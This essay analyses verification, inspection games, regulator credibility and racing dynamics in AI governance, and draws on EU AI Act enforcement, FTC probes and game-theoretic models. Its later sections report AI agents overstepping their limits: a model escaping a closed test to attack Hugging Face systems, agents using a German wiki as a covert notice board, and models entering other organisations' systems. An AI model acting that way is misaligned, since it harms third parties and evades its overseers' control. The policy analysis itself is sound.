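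[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. If *λ* is 0.2, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 2, then *τ* must be at least 50%.

But A also learns things that would help it in a war or an arms race. If A learns too much, it will gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If that happens once *τ* rises above 40%, no level of inspection works for both sides. If it happens only above 70%, any level from 50% to 70% works. Without this trade-off between transparency and security, B could always open itself up enough to make an agreement possible.

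Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspections of these sites could have revealed how to do it. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Similarly, if an AI developer refused to show its training code, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was hiding a violation or protecting a trade secret.

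*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could verify five families of possible AI agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the study, says an ideal scheme would show that a party is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure.

### The INF Treaty, and how AI differs from missiles

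The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the trade-off in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could miss these missiles because they travelled on mobile launchers, so both countries needed inspections. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections of their own sites either.

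When talks resumed in 1985, the United States moved towards narrower inspections. It proposed access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman report that American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement, but accepted it because the chance of detection was high enough and the risk to their own secrets was much lower. Soviet leaders concluded that their military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

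The nearest AI equivalent to the sensor may be what Shavit calls a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer brings its training record to the cluster, the computers repeat chosen segments of the training, and the inspector learns only whether the results match the record and whether the run followed the rules. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar arrangement in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but warn that the facility would need access to the developer's code and might require new hardware or very strict security to prevent leaks.

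INF Treaty inspectors knew what a banned missile looked like, but a forbidden AI training run can use the same chips as a permitted one and differ only in its code and data. Inspectors therefore need to check what the developer most wants to keep secret. Most technology has both civilian and military uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states that want to limit weapons without giving up valuable civilian uses. AI chips are an extreme case because the same chip can help design medicines or weapons.

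Destroying a model also proves less than destroying a missile. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them without leaving a trace, and may be able to run the copy on ordinary computers. But because a model consists entirely of numbers, a developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to establish some facts about it without showing it to anyone.

### Aims, algorithms and small training runs

No current method can verify a developer's aims. A perfect training record shows what the developer did, but not what it plans to do with the model. Complying with a technical rule also doesn't prove that a model is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might confirm that a developer used fewer than a certain number of operations, but someone would still have to show that staying below that number prevents the harm.

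Small training runs would also mostly escape detection. Fine-tuning a model to make it more dangerous may take so few chips that random inspections would almost never find them. Shavit leaves personal computers out of the system because monitoring them would mean surveilling ordinary people.

Progress in algorithms is even harder to verify, because a researcher can discover a better training method with a small experiment or on paper. It also weakens the checks on large training runs. Suppose better algorithms each year halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take an eighth as many. At the company with 100,000 chips, inspectors would then need about 6,200 inspections a year instead of 770 to have the same chance of catching the run. If the required computing kept falling, the developer could eventually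 train the model entirely on chips that nobody monitors.

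## Making the regulator's own promises believable

Inspectors who know how to check a developer's claims still need a reason to do it. Developers and the public want a regulator to make four promises, and it may later be tempted to break any of them:

- *It will inspect and penalise as announced.* Inspections cost money, and they look wasteful once companies have started to comply.
- *It will keep secrets.* An official who has read a developer's files could leak them, or take what she learned to a job at a rival.
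- *It will not punish honest reports.* A company that reports its own accident has handed over the evidence, so a fine becomes easy to impose and probably popular.
- *It will not change the rules once firms have invested.* A company that has paid to comply cannot get its money back, whatever the regulator does next.

### The inspection game

Suppose a developer gains 5 by secretly skipping a safety test, but pays a fine of 25 if the regulator inspects. An inspection costs the regulator 4 and always finds the violation in time to prevent 20 of harm to the public. In the table, the developer's payoff comes first and the regulator's second.

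| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Developer cheats | −20, −4 | 5, −20 |

If the regulator always inspected, the developer would comply and the inspections would be a waste of money. If the regulator then stopped, the developer would cheat, and inspections would be worthwhile again. In equilibrium, neither side can let the other predict what it will do. The developer is indifferent between cheating and complying when the chance of inspection *p* satisfies

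5 − 25*p* = 0, so *p* = 20%.

The regulator is indifferent between inspecting and staying away when the chance of a violation *q* satisfies

20*q* − 4 = 0, so *q* = 20%.

The fine appears only in the first equation. If it doubles to 50, the regulator relies on the larger fine and halves its inspection rate to 10%, so the violation rate stays at 20%. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point about criminal penalties in 1989. Larger fines deter cheating if the chance of detection stays the same, but here the regulator chooses that chance.

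Violations fall if inspections become cheaper or catching a cheat becomes more valuable to the regulator. If an inspection cost 2 instead of 4, the violation rate would be 10%. Better tools for checking technical claims would therefore reduce cheating even if the regulator did not inspect more often. Real regulators set their budgets a year or more ahead, so a larger fine could deter developers for some time before inspections became less frequent.

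### Promising to inspect anyway

The regulator could do much better by committing to inspect 21% of the time. A developer that cheated would then lose 0.25 on average, so it would comply. The inspections would cost the regulator 0.84 per developer, compared with an average loss of 4 in the original equilibrium. But once every developer complies, the next inspection will cost 4 and find nothing, so the regulator has no immediate reason to carry it out. Developers can work this out, so violations go back to 20%.

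The regulator also has to want violations to end. In the table, catching a cheat is worth 20 because it prevents harm. Suppose the 20 is instead a bonus for the inspector, and the inspector doesn't bear the harm from violations it misses. The inspector then breaks even in the original equilibrium and loses 0.84 per developer if it stops all cheating. An agency that depends on its catches for money or praise is better off if some developers keep cheating. The bounty that Bova and colleagues rejected had the same problem.

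Reputation can help, because a regulator deals with the same developers every year. If the developers could see that it had stopped inspecting, it would save 0.84 this year but lose 3.16 in every later year. Even a rather short-sighted regulator would therefore keep inspecting, as long as it valued next year at more than 21% of this one.

Developers may not be able to tell whether the regulator is inspecting as often as it promised. If it independently gave each of only five developers a 21% chance of inspection each year, it would inspect none of them in about 31% of years, so a year without inspections is weak evidence of a broken promise. The regulator could hold the random draw in public and publish how many inspections it completed, which would let everyone tell whether a lack of inspections was due to chance or neglect.

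A legislature could also impose a statutory duty to inspect, which takes the decision away from officials. But the legislature still controls the budget. If it funds an inspection rate of 15%, every developer in this example will cheat. Real developers differ in how much they gain by cheating, so compliance would decline more gradually, but an underfunded duty can still fail badly.

### Users who watch the regulator

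Regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' basic model have no reason to enforce the rules, because they receive funding whenever people adopt AI. The researchers tried two ways of giving regulators a reason to enforce them. In most of their calculations, adoption is worth 4 to the regulator, safety work costs the developer 0.5, and the punishment for an unsafe developer is 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator either 0.5 or 5.

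In the first version, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing the developer, enforcement costs 0.5, and every user adopts AI. If a share *y* of developers complies, enforcement pays only when

1.5(1 − *y*) > 0.5,

which means that more than a third of developers must be cheating. This is the inspection game again. In some of the simulations, regulators enforced the rules while cheating was common, developers responded by complying, regulators lost interest, and cheating returned. When unsafe AI left users worse off than having no AI, trust did not develop in the researchers' finite-population simulations even with the reward.

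In the second version, users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is good, so a lax regulator loses its funding. If all developers comply and a share *x* of users does this, a regulator does better by enforcing when 4*x* > 0.5, or when *x* is above 12.5%. The share must be larger to make developers comply, because the punishment applies only to products that people use. If every regulator enforces, a developer does better by complying when 1.5*x* > 0.5, or when *x* is above a third. Regulators and developers then have a reason to keep behaving well even when nobody is cheating, which the reward could not give them.

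Discernment fails if enforcement is expensive. At a cost of 5, a regulator loses money by enforcing even if doing so wins back every user. In the simulations, people then adopted less AI than they did without discernment and missed out on products that would have done them some good. High costs are plausible because testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power and scarce experts. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend public spending on the capacity to test AI. They also suggest registering models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system, and having regulators publish the tests they plan to run.

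In this model, discerning users check the regulator's record before deciding whether to adopt AI, and everyone else refuses it. If everyone else instead adopted AI without checking, the regulator would still have a reason to enforce as long as more than 12.5% of users were discerning, since only their choice depends on what it does. The others would benefit from this checking without doing any themselves. But checking takes effort, so discerning users might stop once everything seemed safe.

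The good outcome also requires enough trust at the start. If hardly anyone adopts AI, regulators earn almost nothing by enforcing and developers gain nothing from safety work. The researchers also acknowledge that users in their model cannot choose between AI systems, that companies cannot move to a country with weaker rules, and that the model does not fully capture the race between developers.

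### Language models as regulators, developers and users

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the same game. In each game, three copies of one model took the roles of user, developer and regulator. The researchers told the copies the payoffs but did not let them communicate. Games lasted either one round or ten.

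Discerning users, who can take the regulator's reputation into account, had opposite effects on the two models. In one-round games, GPT-4o trusted and complied more when users were discerning, even when enforcement was expensive and the theory predicted failure. Mistral Large with such users mostly ended up with no trust, unsafe development and lax regulation, even when enforcement was cheap and the theory predicted success.

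When GPT-4o played the game over ten rounds, the developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while the users showed little trust throughout. With Mistral Large, trust and cooperation dipped and then recovered. When the researchers gave one of the players a personality, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, both models mostly settled on no trust, unsafe products and lax enforcement.

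These results are very weak evidence of how people would behave. No human played the game for comparison, and since the two models reacted to discernment in opposite ways, at least one of them must be a poor guide to how people would react. The models had no money or customers to lose. Their roles were also labelled "regulator" or "developer", so their choices may reflect what people write about regulators rather than the payoffs. Buscemi and colleagues suspect some of this and present their explanations as hypotheses. They also warn against automating the governance of AI. The disagreement between the models supports that warning, because a government that asked a language model to predict how the public would react to a new regulator might get a different answer from another model.

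### What people say about companies and regulators

The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Most of the AI experts in the study were also doubtful about both. In a Pew study of 25 countries that October, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

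The theory depends on people trusting a good regulator and abandoning a bad one. People who distrust every regulator give a regulator no reason to improve, and neither do people who say they distrust regulators but use AI every day anyway. The differences between the EU, the United States and China suggest that people do distinguish between regulators, but their answers may only reflect their opinion of those governments in general. Both surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026 and the EU's power to enforce its main rules on AI models, so people had very little enforcement to judge.

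### Europe's first months of enforcement

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. These include loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would then become mandatory.

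The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. This may be a sensible use of officials' time, but because the Commission did not name the recipients, outsiders cannot tell whether it left out the companies it understood best or those it was reluctant to annoy.

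In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked for information. Constantin's publication had not verified the report. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, and that nobody outside knew whether it had sent simple requests or formal decisions. The AI Office had started to keep its promise to inspect, but it was too early to tell whether it would keep its promise to penalise.

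The Commission may not have the power to act on the incidents that worried it most. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and attacks real systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act does not cover such cases. A Commission official told Euronews that it could cover them if the escape affected the EU market. If the lawyers are right, no inspection rate will deter developers from running careless tests, because the regulator could not penalise what it found.

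Capacity is another constraint. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Office can also consult a scientific panel of independent experts, most of them academics. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

Using outside experts makes it harder to keep developers' secrets. Each panel member has signed a declaration of confidentiality, which the Commission can use against a leaker if it can identify one. But if 20 people read a file and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18%. If only five read it, the chance is about 5%. A short list of readers and a log of who opened each document would probably reassure developers more than additional signatures would, though fewer readers may also miss more problems.

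### Keeping honest reports safe

Suppose an AI developer has an accident, with a 30% chance of it coming to light if the developer says nothing. The fine for hiding it is 25, so the average fine for staying silent is 7.5. The regulator promises to fine developers only 5 if they report, which makes reporting the better choice.

Once the regulator has the report, however, it could break its promise and impose the full penalty of 25. If developers think it will do so with probability *w*, their expected penalty for reporting is 5 + 20*w*. When *w* is above 12.5%, this is higher than the expected penalty for staying silent, so they stop reporting.

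The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance alone would not stop the Commission from using the reported facts to justify a fine.

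OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but that does not show it would report an accident nobody else knew about. Hugging Face had announced the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI publicly said its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

OpenAI also reported that its agents had used a German wiki as a notice board. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents between May and July. According to ABC Color, a Commission spokesman confirmed on September 7 that the Commission had received OpenAI's report but would not say when it received it. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI or the researchers came forward first.

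In a third case, the RubyGems incident, OpenAI filed no formal report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, which would make it hard to punish OpenAI for not filing a report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

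According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. It announced them and, if the Euronews report is right, later received a demand for more information. Such a demand is not a punishment, and regulators need to follow up on reports, but a developer that had never searched its records could still conclude that it was safer not to start. The Commission could discourage this by being harsher on companies that don't search than on those that search and find incidents.

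Aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes by separating the body that receives the reports from the body that punishes them. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to fine them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. AI regulators could copy the separation and the waiver, but anonymity would be much harder to provide, because only a handful of companies run models of this kind and most incidents would reveal which one was involved.

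### When the deadline moves

The EU kept its August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models but postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants. An amending law moved the first of these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and others from August 2027 to August 2028. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review, six days before the first deadline. Companies that had prepared for that deadline had already spent money on compliance.

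Suppose preparing early costs a company 30. If it waits and the deadline holds, it has to rush and pays 45. If it waits and the EU postpones the deadline, the work costs only 20, because better guidance is available by then. The company therefore expects to save money by waiting if it thinks the deadline has less than a 40% chance of holding. A postponement gives companies a reason to think the next deadline is less likely to hold.

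Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same logic. Companies that expect a postponement do not prepare, and once enough of them are unprepared, enforcing the deadline would do more damage than postponing it. In this case, the technical standards that were supposed to tell companies how to comply were also late, so enforcing the deadline would have punished companies partly for that delay. The EU could have avoided some of the damage to its credibility by stating at the start that the duties would apply a fixed time after the standards were ready, so that companies knew what a delay depended on.

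### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on consumer law for the investigation of AI companies it confirmed on September 30. *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and can seek civil penalties. As of October 1, the agency had not said whether it had found any violations or what it might do about them, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

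The FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, relying partly on an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, says the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. If the agency compares the marketing with the documents, it could penalise a company for claiming to be safer than it was. Breaking a voluntary promise would then carry a legal penalty, which most safety frameworks lack. But a developer could protect itself by promising less, unless a law required certain commitments.

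The FTC announced no schedule of inspections before the incidents, so its investigation can't show that it keeps such promises. But the investigation does show that an agency can act under a president who dislikes regulation. Trump had called warnings about AI a "HOAX" earlier that month, and the day before the FTC confirmed the investigation, he described the White House Accord as "morally" binding. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which in Engadget's view is more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Developers and the public may reasonably wonder whether the agency would continue if the White House asked it to stop.

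### Independent agencies and standards bodies

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in monetary policy by making central banks independent. The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1985 that a government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because people would then believe the promise to keep it low. A similar approach works in the inspection game. If an independent inspectorate valued catching a cheat at 40 instead of 20, the violation rate would fall from 20% to 10%. The inspectorate's stronger desire to catch cheats would make its threats believable, though it might be too hard on small mistakes.

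A regulator stays independent only as long as politicians respect its independence. The FTC's founding law lets a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without giving any of these reasons. Fixed terms help most when a court will enforce them and the agency does not have to ask the government for money every year.

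Governments can also delegate the writing of standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for advanced AI in July 2026. Such a body can revise a test in weeks, while a legislature may need years, and it can pay salaries that attract people who understand the models. A US Senate bill would give a similar task to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, authorising it to develop guidance and performance benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. These would be voluntary, so the centre could not promise that anyone would follow them.

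The main danger of delegation is that the industry will supply most of the experts and perhaps the money. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the FAA's control over such arrangements in 2020. A standards body with close ties to developers could still write useful tests, since writing them requires knowing how the models work. It would be much less believable if it also decided who had passed, unless a public agency repeated some of its checks and could overrule it.

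### The FRONTIER Act

The leading proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, combines public oversight with private inspectors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements would depend on the developer's size and include risk management plans, incident reports and independent audits.

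Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for this kind of system, describes a bill under which the government would license competing organisations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The government could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable. Even Fathom thinks the bill gives the government too few ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. That weakens the promise to penalise, since a regulator with only a drastic power may hesitate to use it.

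The threat to revoke a verifier's licence may also be less believable if there are only two or three verifiers. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, four large accounting firms remained. In 2005, prosecutors built a case against one of them, KPMG, but settled without a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another firm. A regulator could make the threat more believable by requiring every developer to have a second verifier ready to take over.

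A statute would be harder to reverse than the 2023 executive order that the next administration revoked, but the plan offers developers only limited stability. The broader package from which the FRONTIER Act came would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but only for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. One of its authors, Representative Lori Trahan, has said through her office that it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee on September 17. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that Congress could combine the package into one bill ready for a floor vote in December. Until Congress decides, a developer that spends money to comply with California's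 rules cannot be sure how long they will apply.

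## Agreeing on safety among rivals

In Askell and colleagues' two-company game, trust matters only if a company gains more by cooperating with a careful rival than by exploiting it. The same is true of governments competing over AI. Rivals that want to slow down together therefore need to know how much reassurance is enough and when they also need penalties.

### When reassurance is enough

Suppose two developers earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. A careful developer earns 0 against a careless one, which earns 8. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, care is the better choice when

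10*p* ≥ 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 2/3.

If each party thinks the other is only 60% likely to be careful, both will cut corners and earn 4, and each will conclude that it was right to worry. A costly signal or an evaluator's report could prevent this by raising *p* above two-thirds, without any fines.

Now suppose the careless developer earns 12 instead of 8. Care would then require

10*p* ≥ 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 2,

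which is impossible, so reassurance can't help without a penalty. If cheating costs *F* on average, care is the better choice when *p* ≥ (4 − *F*)/2. An average penalty of 3 is enough for a developer that is at least 50% sure of its rival, and with a penalty of 4 it needn't trust its rival at all. If outsiders discover only half of all breaches, the fines themselves have to be 6 and 8.

More competitors make trust harder. Suppose five developers face the original payoffs, and a single careless rival leaves a careful developer with nothing. Being careful is then the better choice only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all four rivals are careful. If they decide independently, each must be just over 90% likely to be careful.

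### Spending a lead on safety

These payoffs don't depend on who is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

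When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster in four examples, calculated with the researchers' formulas under different assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | *e* | *μ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
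| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk falls when the teams are less hostile, and it usually rises when there are more of them. It is always lowest when the teams know nothing about each other or themselves.

When capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could overtake it by dropping all precautions. Two very capable teams therefore race dangerously if they know they are equally capable. When each team knows only its own capability, a highly capable team expects to win and can be careful, so the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak.

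The model leaves out luck, and only the winner's precautions matter. The teams also cannot make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that less hostile teams could agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would.

### When knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If their capabilities minus their safety levels are *k₁* and *k₂*, the first state wins with probability

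e^(*mk₁*) / (e^(*mk₁*) + e^(*mk₂*)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10.

Decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is high. In the plotted example, the threshold is *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. Below that, two states that know they are level gain little by cutting corners and soon become more careful. States that cannot see each other's capabilities respond less, because the weaker ones still fear that they are behind.

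More information about a rival is most dangerous when the two sides are hostile, the information shows that they are nearly level in the race, and a small lead would decide it. Information can make a race safer if it shows that one side is far ahead or that fears about a rival were exaggerated. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

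Emery-Xu and colleagues offer some historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had many. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved what a close rival could do, and it set off the space race.

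These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, since there is only one for each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private). The missile build-up also shows a state spending more on weapons, which isn't the same as taking more risk with each one. But the Soviet example suggests that AI companies and governments should be wary of exaggerating their progress to discourage rivals, because the rivals may speed up instead.

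The models deal with information about capability, but a developer in the assurance example needs to know about conduct, specifically whether its rival is careful. Rivals could therefore let an evaluator report whether each had followed the agreed rules, while keeping detailed test scores private. This would be difficult when a rule applies only to very capable AI systems, because announcing that a company had to follow it would also reveal how far the company had progressed.

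### Capable laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that start with limited knowledge of a dangerous technology. In every period, each has some chance of learning more. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Each can see how much the other knows, and a disaster is worse for both than losing.

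In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A laggard that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can wait. A laggard that is only somewhat behind may gamble on a version it barely understands, if it is hostile enough and that version still gives it a reasonable chance of winning, so the risk falls if it catches up. When the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, it stays cautious while behind, and the risk rises if it catches up.

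Being evenly matched is riskier in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each team chooses its precautions only once, whereas the states in the other model can learn while they wait. Which model describes AI better depends partly on whether a company that holds back for a few months can still compete afterwards.

Safety research can also backfire. Suppose using a technology carries a 20% chance of disaster, so a state takes the risk in only one case out of four. The overall risk is 5%. If researchers halve the danger to 10% and the state always goes ahead, the overall risk doubles to 10%. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect eventually disappears, because once states are using the most powerful version, making it safer can only help. A joint slowdown that gave researchers more time might therefore need to limit what companies could do with the results.

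### Punishing broken pledges instead of all risks

Penalties can make careless developers work safely, but they can also discourage risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a way to avoid this. As in Alalawi and colleagues' model, participants copy whoever is doing better. Two developers race through about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000 and share a benefit of 4 in each round. Working safely costs 1 per round. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast, but loses everything with probability *r*.

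With *s* at 1.5 and *r* at 50%, a developer's average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Both would rather have 51 than 38.5, but being unsafe pays better whatever the rival does. The outcome changes with the risk:

- If *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%, both developers do better by taking the risk.
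- If *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%, developers learn to be safe without any rules.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if both were safe, but they learn to be unsafe.

The researchers first let safe developers punish any unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slowed the punisher. When punishment slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, it discouraged risk-taking even where *r* was low and both developers would have gained from taking risks.

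They then made safety a voluntary pledge that applied only if both developers signed. Signatories could punish a partner that broke the pledge, but nobody could punish a developer that had openly refused to sign. At low risk, developers that refused to sign and took risks became the most common. At somewhat higher risk, most developers signed, kept their word and punished cheats. At the highest risk, most were safe without signing. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats instead. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then broke the pledge.

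The pledge works partly because developers can see when a rival refuses to sign. Most signatories in the model then work unsafely, so a developer can't exploit them by staying out. A regulator doesn't need to know the level of risk, because developers decide for themselves whether signing is worthwhile.

Letting developers refuse the pledge without punishment is a weakness when a disaster could harm other people. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which loses its winnings. A real developer might accept a risk of causing a pandemic that almost everyone else would reject, and the scheme would not punish it for refusing to pledge. Han and colleagues also assume that somebody can find out which company broke a pledge and slow it down. They analyse a short race between two developers. With more than two, there is no longer a range of risks at which developers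 become safe without rules.

### "We will if they will"

Each signatory in that model promises to be careful as long as the other is. This protects a developer from being the only careful one. It can also provide the missing penalty if the two interact repeatedly.

Suppose the payoffs in the example where cheating earns 12 are monthly. Each developer stays careful until it discovers that the other has cheated, and is then careless for good. A developer that cheats earns 12 a month until its rival finds out and 4 a month afterwards, while two honest developers earn 10 a month each. If the race has a 10% chance of ending each month, cheating earns less on average than honesty as long as the rival discovers it within 13 months. If the chance is 30%, the rival has to discover it within three months. Conditional promises therefore need faster checks as the race nears its end.

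Conditional promises can also fail without anybody breaking them. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, neither has to start. One solution is to slow down in small steps, so that whoever goes first risks little. Another is to have all the promises take effect at the same moment, once enough parties have signed, but this becomes less likely as the required number of signatories grows. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some still have not. If a company's promise depends on all five of its rivals joining, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, there is only about a 33% chance that the company will ever have to keep it.

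*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. It repeats its author's argument from June that Anthropic would never have to slow down, because at least one rival would always refuse.

Somebody also has to certify that the condition has been met. If each company judges its rivals, it can excuse its own breach by accusing one of them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. It suggested that "close" might mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but it named nobody to estimate that chance or to decide which projects were safety-conscious, which left the condition open to interpretation. An evaluator with access to every company would be a more believable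 judge, especially if it had to announce its verdict by a fixed date.

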